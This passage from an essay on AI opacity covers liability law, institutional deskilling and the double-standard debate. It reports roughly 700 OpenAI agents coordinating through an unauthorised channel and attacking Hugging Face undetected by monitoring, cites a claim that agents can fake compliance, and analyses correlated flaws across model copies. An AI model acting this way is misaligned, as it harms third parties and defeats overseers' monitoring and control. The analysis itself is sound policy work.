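The wholesaler must also show that a company's carelessness caused the harm. An expert might find the faulty line of code in ordinary software, but with a model the best substitute is to replay the event many times. Bathaee points out that this is possible only if the company kept a snapshot, a copy of the AI as it was at the time.

Suppose an expert gives the snapshot the records from that night 1,000 times, and it switches off the cooling 30 times. (Models pick their words partly at random, so replays differ.) When the expert deletes a message about electricity prices, it happens once. If $r_1$ is the failure rate with the suspected cause and $r_0$ the rate without it, the probability that the message made the difference is

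$$P = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1} = \frac{30 - 1}{30} \approx 97\%$$

The formula assumes that the message never prevents a failure. American civil courts usually require only a probability above 50%, so this would be strong evidence, and the expert would not have read any of the network's activations.

The same formula can defeat a claim about poor training. If proper training would have reduced the failures from 30 to 20, the probability that careless training caused this failure is 10/30, or 33%, and the claim fails even though the training was careless. To find out that 20 failures would have remained, the expert would have to train a new version of the model properly, which could easily cost more than the €40 million at stake.

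Victims first have to find out whose agent caused the harm. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that roughly ten days passed between the OpenAI agents' escape and the company's discovery that its own test was responsible. Staff found the evidence in system logs, after Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. The law faces a new problem when even experts who have all the evidence cannot explain what happened. ASCL's *AI's "Black Box" Problem* argues that secrecy and technical difficulty are not new problems for law, because courts can order disclosure and hear experts.

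### Deciding without an explanation

Courts dealt with unexplained accidents long before AI. In *Byrne v Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by who could not show why. The court reasoned that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, so the owner had to prove otherwise. The wholesaler could make the same argument about a cold store that warms up for six hours.

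The argument is stronger against the warehouse than against the developer. A careful warehouse would have had a backup, so the accident suggests that this one was careless. The developer can reply that even carefully trained models sometimes do inexplicable things. If that is true, the accident is weaker evidence of poor training.

Strict liability avoids this problem because the claimant doesn't have to show carelessness. American courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. After the Hugging Face break-in, Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) proposed applying it to advanced AI, because some risk to digital infrastructure remains whatever precautions developers take. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) adds that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies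 seeking revenue from AI.

Bathaee opposes a general strict liability rule, though he accepts strict liability in the most dangerous settings. He argues that developers who cannot predict harm cannot prevent it or buy the right insurance, and that only large firms could afford the risk. But a developer who cannot predict an agent's behavior can still keep it away from cold stores or charge more for the risk. Insurers cover human drivers without being able to predict any particular crash, although they know how often crashes happen.

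Claimants in the United States would face another hurdle, because a widely used summary of American tort law counts an activity as abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common use and stays very risky even when everyone is careful. Opacity helps to show that the risk remains despite care, but AI in general is plainly in common use. A court might still accept that a narrower activity is abnormally dangerous, such as running tests in which agents try to hack computers.

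### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) largely lets people win compensation without explaining why an AI caused harm. It applies to products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product, except for non-commercial free and open-source software. The law firm CMS notes that many respondents to the public consultation saw the burden of proof as an obstacle.

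Under the Directive, a manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as the law requires. The patient does not have to show intent or carelessness, but still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Several rules make this easier.

Once the patient has made the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present its evidence in an understandable form. Disclosure could include logs, test results and perhaps the snapshot. Disclosure cannot provide an explanation if nobody has one, but it could reveal deliberate choices, such as the limit that Anthropic at first hid from users of Claude Fable 5.

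The court must also presume certain facts unless the company disproves them:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
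| The patient has established a defect, and the damage is typical of it | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical or scientific reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The patient can probably rely on the obvious malfunction, because a cooling agent that switches off the cooling has plainly failed. The rule on technical complexity matters more for subtle failures, such as an AI system that recommends a slightly wrong dose. Under that rule, the patient would still have to show that a defect or a causal link was likely. The rule may therefore help little in Ireland, where civil courts already ask only what is more probable than not, but it should help much more in Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced.

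Without these presumptions, the patient loses the case if nobody can explain the agent's behaviour. Once a presumption applies, the developer loses unless it can show that the agent was sound or that something else caused the harm. This gives developers a financial reason to keep good records and to learn how their models work.

The developer's best defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence has some chance, because existing tools cannot reliably find hidden flaws. It would be hard to sustain if the agent switched off the cooling in 30 of 1,000 replays, since ordinary testing would have caught that, but stronger if the failure happened once in a million. A court can also consider what became discoverable while the developer still controlled the product, which for a hosted model may mean up to the day of the accident.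 Better interpretability tools would therefore weaken this defence, even for companies that chose not to use them.

Under the Directive, a developer cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract, including through its terms of service. Its liability also does not decrease if a defect and a third party together caused the damage. If a hacker had tricked the agent into switching off the cooling, the developer could still owe the patient full compensation, provided the agent was defective.

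The wholesaler cannot claim under these rules, because only natural persons can claim and the Directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. The Directive also does not list purely financial loss as a type of damage, so a person whose savings an AI agent gambled away would also have to rely on other law.

### What is missing in Europe

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with such claims. A Council of the EU document describes it as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims. The European Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents with AI agents and interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. For now, the wholesaler has to rely on national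 negligence law or, more probably, its contract with the warehouse.

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, gives a right to explanation to people significantly affected by a decision based on certain "high-risk" systems, such as applicants for credit. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not require the organisation to explain the model's internal workings or pay compensation. The patient could not use this right, because nobody made a decision about the patient.

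The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include automatic record-keeping, which would give courts more evidence. But an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. Until the duties apply, claimants will have fewer mandatory safety rules to cite when they ask a court to presume a defect.

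### Courts and Congress in the United States

American courts are working out how far existing product liability law covers AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

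In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida and ordered it to pay about $243 million. A Tesla with its Autopilot driving system engaged had run through a junction and killed a woman beside a parked car. The driver admitted reaching for a dropped phone. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla had said it could not find some of the crash data, but an expert for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. The jury could judge warnings, limits and records without knowing how the car's neural networks worked.

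The AI LEAD Act, one of several proposals before Congress, would let people sue developers over defective design, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The bill text on Congress.wiki would require claimants in most design cases to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Although nobody can propose a better set of weights, an expert could propose a limit on what the agent was allowed to switch off.

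The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the final wording covered accidents like the one in the cold store, the wholesaler could recover its €40 million without proving what anyone intended. It would still have to show which model acted and that the action caused the loss. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

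Other plans are less complete. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, draft legislation that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), more bills are expected after Democrats take over both chambers in January. California already makes large developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but according to the California State Senate, this law creates no new liability for harm.

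### Reasons for a refused loan

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations already entitle an applicant who is refused credit to the specific main reasons. A lender cannot simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be the ones that actually affected the decision, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The lender therefore needs to know which inputs mattered, but not how the model combined them. If a model uses 50 numbers about each applicant, the lender can change them one at a time and see how the score moves. Suppose an applicant scores 580 and needs 620. The score would be 640 with average debts but only 590 with average income, so debt is the main reason. Bathaee calls a system a "weak black box" if experts can at least roughly rank its inputs this way.

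The method becomes less reliable when inputs interact. A model might refuse people only if they have both high debts and a short job history, so fixing either would reverse the decision. Two reasonable ways of ranking the inputs could then give different reasons. A language model that reads bank statements and letters is harder still to explain, because it has no fixed list of inputs to vary. It could write out its reasons, but those might not be the ones that led to its decision. Amodei's point about a legal block on mortgage assessments applies best to this kind of system.

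### Can liability prevent a catastrophe?

Liability compensates victims, but it should also make companies careful beforehand. This works badly for the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it has. If an accident has probability $p$ and would cause harm $H$, and the company can pay at most $W$, the accident's expected cost to the company is

$$p \times \min(H, W)$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected cost is only $5 billion and it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. If opacity gives the victims only a 50% chance of winning in court, the developer's expected cost falls to $2.5 billion. Better evidence could raise it back to $5 billion but not to $100 billion,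 and after the worst catastrophes there might be no court to sue in.

Mandatory insurance would raise how much companies can pay, though insurers might refuse to cover catastrophes they cannot price. Courts could also impose punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been large. Porcaro describes the data taken from Hugging Face as fairly benign, so ordinary compensation would reflect little of the danger. Liability probably does more to prevent moderate accidents than catastrophes, though some of the measures it encourages, such as limits on what agents can do, would help against both. Safety reviews before release matter more than liability for preventing catastrophes.

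Liability rules can also discourage companies from inspecting their models. Under negligence, a developer that scans a model and finds a warning sign creates evidence against itself. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes one answer, immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose their practices. But immunity would leave victims uncompensated and remove a reason to be careful. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the flaw, so finding the flaw before it causes harm saves the company money. That is perhaps the best argument for applying strict liability to opaque models in dangerous uses, although knowing about a flaw could still increase punitive damages.

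### Interpretability in court

In American federal courts, the side that calls an expert has to show that the testimony probably rests on reliable methods. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, judges have commonly considered whether others can test a method, how often it is wrong and whether specialists accept it.

Suppose a natural language autoencoder described the agent's activations as "resentment towards the wholesaler". A jury would remember that phrase, but the tool is known to invent details. Nobody has measured well how often such tools wrongly flag sound models, which is the figure a judge most needs. If a tool flags 60% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones, a flag triples the odds of a flaw, raising a 50% probability to 75%, but if it flags 60% of both, a flag leaves the odds unchanged. On present evidence, a judge should probably exclude a tool's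 description offered on its own as proof of why a model acted.

For better evidence, the developer would first need a snapshot of the model that ran that night, the inputs it received and a way to show that nobody had altered either since. Signed records of a model's output, like those Anthropic now keeps, would help. The expert would then need a specific explanation that could be proved wrong, such as that the agent had confused the medicine store with an empty one.

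To test the explanation, the expert could suppress the pattern that represents the empty store and replay the night. If failures fell from 30 in 1,000 to about one, while suppressing other patterns of similar strength left them near 30, the court would have some reason to accept the explanation. The other side's expert should be able to repeat the test, which requires access to the model's weights under the court's protection. The tool should also have a known record from tests on other models, some flawed and some sound, in which the investigators did not know which were which.

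The patient may not need this evidence, because EU courts can presume a defect without knowing its mechanism. It would matter more if the warehouse compensated the wholesaler and then sued the developer. The evidence could then show whether the agent had misread a badly written instruction from the warehouse or would have failed with any instruction.

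## Does relying on opaque AI erode people's understanding of their institutions?

Courts examine individual decisions after they have gone wrong, but most decisions by public offices, hospitals and companies never reach a court. These decisions stay under control because staff know how they are made, can explain them to the people affected and can change the method when it fails. The worry is that institutions will lose this everyday knowledge and the influence it gives people.

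Imagine a benefits office that decides whether people are too ill to work. Caseworkers read medical letters, interview claimants and write a page of reasons. The office then hands the decision to a language model, and erosion could follow in four steps:

1. The model reads the letters and returns "refuse". Nobody can follow the computation behind the answer, and any reasons the model writes may not be the ones that produced it.
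2. Caseworkers stop weighing the evidence. Experienced staff get out of practice, and new staff never learn.
3. The files fill up with outcomes but no reliable reasons, so a later reader cannot work out what standard the office has been applying.
4. A claimant objects, and nobody can say whether the refusal was a mistake. If the model becomes too harsh, nobody knows what to correct.

Opacity directly causes the missing reasons, but caseworkers would get out of practice even if the model's reasoning were perfectly clear.

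### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The legal philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that opaque algorithmic systems can make government less legitimate. By "algocracy" he means governance in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. Officials may still sign off on every decision. Danaher is concerned that these systems work in ways human reason cannot follow, and he sets aside the privacy complaint that they gather data in secret.

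He adapted his argument from the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If good results are what make a government legitimate, and one group reliably gets better results, it seems to follow that this group should rule. Estlund rejected this conclusion because a government that coerces people owes them reasons they can understand. Danaher puts algorithms in the place of the knowledgeable group and argues as follows:

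1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

One of Danaher's examples is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever a shelf has space. Workers know this is meant to save space and time, but they cannot find anything without the software. He thinks knowing the general purpose is not enough when the state uses force against people. Citizens do not need every technical detail, but they must be able to examine and challenge the factors that led to a decision.

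Danaher sees three obstacles to the obvious remedy, which is for governments to use systems people can understand. Companies and agencies keep their methods secret, learning algorithms produce their own rules, and each new algorithm is added to a tangle of older ones. Only the second obstacle involves opacity in the strict sense. The other two would remain even if every model were readable.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. This view and Danaher's agree about the benefits office if claimants have a right to reasons. They disagree about cases like software that times traffic lights, which could be opaque without wronging anyone. The objection seems right about the traffic lights, and it narrows Danaher's worry to decisions that people are entitled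 to challenge.

Danaher does not want to abolish these systems. Algorithms could help an understaffed tax agency find evaders, and a carefully built one might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He thinks governments have to weigh these gains against the loss of understanding, and he is pessimistic about finding a way to get the gains without the loss.

### Gradual disempowerment

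Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, focus on influence more than comprehension. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. A state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Officials and soldiers can also refuse an order.

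If AI does most of this work, the state needs people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can listen less to citizens because they depend less on taxes. Each social system can also weaken the others, for example when companies use economic power to influence laws. In the worst case, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and might not survive. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

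Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies less on opacity than Danaher's does. They warn that officials may find AI decisions too complex to review without more AI, and that laws written by machines may become incomprehensible. One of their many proposed remedies is to require AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable. But they think people could lose influence mainly because a government that does not need its citizens' taxes or labour has less reason to listen to them, and that would be true even if every model were readable.

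The argument is a forecast that depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace people in most roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to track whether the process is under way, such as measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

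### Do people lose skills they stop using?

The best evidence on lost practice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began routinely using AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. They counted only procedures done without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

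The review found no other direct evidence of lost skill. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so differences in patients or season might explain part of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

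| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last.

The trial still does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish hospitals were still using AI for other procedures, so their doctors may have become used to its help. The Norwegian doctors worked without it for the whole last phase and may have quickly recovered any lost skill. A temporary loss would matter less to an institution than a permanent one,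 as long as staff get the chance to practise without AI.

Neither study tested whether opacity matters, but a tool that perfectly explained every spot it marked would spare the doctor just as much searching.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Readable models would help staff only if they used the explanations well, and experiments on this are discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

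*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing a perfectly readable model. In its experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some saw how the formula worked, while others saw only its answers. Those who saw how a short formula worked could predict its answers better. But people who saw the workings were worse at noticing when the formula made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

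Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people who saw an explanation were less likely to accept a wrong answer, because checking the explanation took less effort than solving the maze.

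These participants were not professionals, and the AI systems were much simpler than current ones. Still, the results suggest that a caseworker would need explanations they can check. They could check "Refused because the March letter says she can lift 20 kg" by reading one line of the letter, whereas "Refused because the evidence shows moderate capacity" sounds reasonable but gives them nothing to check. Prose descriptions of a model's activations could have the same weakness, since they are easy to read and hard to verify.

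### More code than anyone reads

Software is a case where people can read the work but there is too much of it. Any engineer at a company can read a proposed code change, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and colleagues normally review changes before accepting them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 they had nearly done so, and about 90% of changes were labelled as AI-written.

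The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%.

Of every 100 changes in early 2025, about 11 had no human reviewer. By the end of the period, there were 310 changes for every original 100, and about 99 of those 310 had no human reviewer, a ninefold increase. The number that drew a written comment rose only from about 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout and approved a growing number of others without comment.

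Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. These measures would miss slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, and the company was unusually well prepared for AI. Even if the code was as good as before, the company's engineers had read less of it.

A simple formula shows the limit. If staff have $H$ hours for reading, the system makes $N$ decisions, and understanding one takes $t$ hours, the share they can follow is at most

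$$\frac{H}{N \times t}$$

Suppose the benefits office has ten reviewers who can each read for 120 hours a month, and each decision takes half an hour to understand. Together they can understand 2,400 decisions a month. If the model makes 24,000 a month, they can understand 10% of them. Better interpretability that halved the reading time would raise this share to 20%, but it would fall back to 10% if the office then doubled the number of decisions.

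Scientific publishing may be approaching the same limit. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects that AI will eventually both write and review papers, because it produces text faster than people can read it. He proposes that human reviewers mostly ignore the writing, which no longer shows how much effort went into the work. This would leave reviewers more attention for other evidence, but it would not help people understand more of the literature.

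### Correct proofs that people do not yet understand

In mathematics, whether a result is correct can be almost completely separate from whether people understand it. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that computers have checked. Such a proof is written in a formal language like Lean, and a small program verifies that every step follows from earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about, but anyone can inspect the proof, and they do not have to trust the opaque model that found it.

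On 11 September 2026, about a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, 25 Fields Medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, describes the growing alarm behind it. The medallists accepted that AI can now solve important open problems. But according to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, they objected that solving problems is only a tool and a stand-in for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

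For most of the history of mathematics, solved problems were a good measure of understanding. Someone who solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it, sometimes over decades or centuries. An AI company that treats solved problems as a score can get the answer without the rest of this process. The medallists also worry about students, because teachers set problems mainly to develop their abilities. If machines solve them, fewer people may learn to do research, just as new caseworkers may never learn to assess a claim.

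Not every mathematician agrees. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), argues that mathematical understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a basic result in algebra, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen writes that "it may take a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI's proof, but he does not think this is necessarily a flaw.

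Nguyen is right that mathematicians may come to understand a proof that nobody understands today, since it is public and permanent and they can keep studying it. But in the older example, the people who wrote each part understood it as they wrote it. With an AI proof, people may begin trying to understand it only after it exists, and the next result may arrive before they finish. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that "what we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas 2026). On that view, correct proofs that nobody has studied are unfinished work.

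Every step of the model's formal proof is visible, so opacity is not the main problem here. The formal steps can still obscure the idea that led the model to the proof, and interpretability might help if researchers could find that idea in the model's activations. Nobody has shown that this is possible for a major result.

Mathematicians can be sure that an answer is right before they understand it, but the benefits office often has to examine the reasons for an answer to find out whether it is right. No program can certify that a person is too ill to work, because the rules depend on words such as "reasonable" and on evidence that people interpret differently.

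### What audit and appeal could save

People could not follow every decision even if models were readable, but to keep an institution in check they have only ever needed to be able to examine the ones that matter. Suppose auditors at the office described earlier, which makes 24,000 decisions a month, read 300 chosen at random and find no unlawful reason in any of them. By the statistical rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all decisions rest on an unlawful reason. At half an hour per decision, the audit takes 150 hours. If 2% of claimants appeal, reading their 480 cases takes another 240, so the office needs only 390 of its 1,200 reading hours for both.

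Whether those hours achieve anything depends heavily on how readable the model is, because opacity does the most harm when someone tries to challenge or repair a decision. If auditors can't read the model, they can still compare refusal rates between groups or replay a case with one fact changed, as lenders can when working out why they refused a loan. These methods detect some faults but can miss a reason that nobody thought to test. With a readable model, an auditor could see that the refusal rested on a misread letter, the appeal officer could correct it, and engineers could look for other claims with the same error.

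Danaher doubts that human review is enough even when a system is interpretable. Few claimants or judges could examine a model themselves, so most would depend on experts to explain it, and power would pass from the algorithm to the experts. This is a drawback, but probably a smaller one than having no explanation. A claimant can ask for a second expert, and experts who disagree can show a judge where the uncertainty lies. People already depend on specialists for medicine and tax law. Danaher accepts this but does not think such dependence is worth preserving if people could overcome it.

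Appeals also miss people who do not know something has gone wrong. A claimant who receives a confidently worded letter may assume it is correct, and someone whom the model wrongly approves has no reason to complain. Random audits can catch some of these cases, but only if the auditors can still recognize a good decision.

An office that handles 24,000 claims a month could preserve its caseworkers' judgement by having them decide one claim in twenty, or 1,200 a month, before seeing the model's answer. Interpretability cannot preserve that judgement. The office would have to pay for the time, but its staff would stay in practice, and auditors could start with the claims on which staff and the model disagreed.

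## People and organisations are opaque too, so why does AI opacity matter?

A benefits office whose caseworkers keep up their skills can check a model against their judgement, but nobody can read a caseworker's mind either. Voters cannot see why a minister preferred one policy to another, and outsiders rarely know why a company took a risk. Societies still govern ministers and companies, using incentives, audits, separation of powers, track records and punishment. If these methods are enough for ministers, it is not obvious why an AI model should have to be readable.

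### The double-standard argument

People often misreport their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none named its position as a reason. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes later "choice blindness" experiments in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and an experimenter secretly swapped the photographs. Most people did not notice, and sincerely explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

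In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) used evidence of this kind to argue that critics hold AI to a double standard. When judges or loan officers explain a decision, they name the few factors that mattered most. They do not describe what happened in their brains, and nobody asks them to. Judges sometimes settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent to support it. On this view, people affected by an AI system's decisions should get the same ordinary kind of reasons. A driver, for example, could be told that fewer trips at night would have meant cheaper insurance. Demanding an account of the system's inner workings could keep accurate systems out of medicine and law, where they might do the most good.

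Zerilli and colleagues would base the strictness of the checks on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be fair if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

Others have reached similar conclusions. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute public unease about algorithms to people's mistaken belief that they understand how others make decisions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that regulators can judge cars and medicines by testing them, without access to the manufacturers' internal processes. *Institutional AI* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that because capable AI agents can fake compliance, alignment "cannot depend on what is happening inside their cognition" and must depend on external rules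 with predictable consequences. If that is right, interpretability matters much less than most of its supporters think.

### What the hidden part might contain

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that AI may be as transparent as people but argues that its hidden processes may be more dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so people know roughly what a stranger's hidden processes can lead to. AI systems change quickly and come from very different data, so experience with one is a weaker guide to the next. Hill takes up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that an AI might turn the universe into paper clips because it found a strange way of following its instructions, one that no human official would choose. Hill calls human opacity "safe", which understates the harm people have done to one another, but the argument needs only that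 people are more predictable than AI.

Peters points out that giving reasons can change how people behave afterwards. In follow-up experiments, people who had been tricked into defending a face they had not chosen kept choosing it later. Their explanations were false about the original choice but became a fair guide to future ones, partly because others criticise people who do not act on the reasons they give. Programs that explain an AI system's decisions do not change the system in this way. If such a program attributes a prediction of reoffending to a person's age when the model relied on ethnicity, the model will go on relying on ethnicity.

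This applies less well to current language models, whose written reasoning may influence their answers. But that influence normally ends with the conversation, unless the system stores what it wrote.

The dispute is still open in medicine, where *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. One problem is that both sides compare one person with one machine. Peters notes that another critic, Maclure, replies that legal norms and social checks surround human decisions and make up for individual failings. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* gives the example of clients who accept a solicitor's advice without a full account of the reasoning, because the solicitor works within a system of competence, independence and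 accountability. Zerilli and colleagues could answer that institutions can put the same checks around an AI system, so the important question is whether those checks would still work.

### What keeps opaque people in check

Five conditions do much of the work when institutions govern people whose minds they cannot read:

- **Shared psychology:** people can guess what others want and fear.
- **Limited speed and reach:** one person can do only so much before somebody notices.
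- **Independence:** one official's corruption does not make the next official corrupt.
- **Fear of loss:** people have jobs, money and freedom to lose.
- **A useful record:** a person's past conduct helps to predict the future.

AI systems meet the first condition only in part. Language models learn from human writing, so much of their output is familiar. But Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that the models are unreliable in ways people are not. For example, small changes in wording can alter their answers. Their familiar manner probably makes these failures harder to expect.

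The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 tested the limits on speed and reach. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them took part in the six-day attack (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation (Fortune, 2026). If 700 employees had tried the same thing, one of them would probably have warned somebody.

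Developers can restore some of these limits by capping how many copies run and what each can access. Reid and colleagues recommend shifting oversight towards such limits, because a failure can spread through a system faster than a person can step in. Doing so gives up some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

### One flaw in every copy

Requiring two signatures on a payment works because two officials are unlikely to be corrupt at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that each has a 1% chance of approving a fraudulent payment. If the two are independent, the chance that both approve it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose two copies of one model do the job, and there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that makes it approve the payment. Both copies would share the flaw, so the chance that both approve is 1 in 100, and the second signature adds no protection.

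Two different models fall somewhere in between. If each fails with probability $p$ and their failures have correlation $\rho$ (0 for independent, 1 for identical), then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.01$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the chance is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the chance for independent officials. Models from different companies may well be correlated, because developers train them on much of the same text.

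Using many copies of one model makes this worse. Among 1,000 independent officials who each have a 1% chance of being corrupt, about ten will be corrupt, and the other 990 can catch them. With 1,000 copies of the model, the expected number of flawed copies is also ten, but there is a 99% chance that none has the flaw and a 1% chance that they all do. If they all have it, no sound copy is left to detect it.

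The 700 agents at Hugging Face ran on just two models, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found evidence that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident, and every copy of a model shares the bad behaviour it learned in training.

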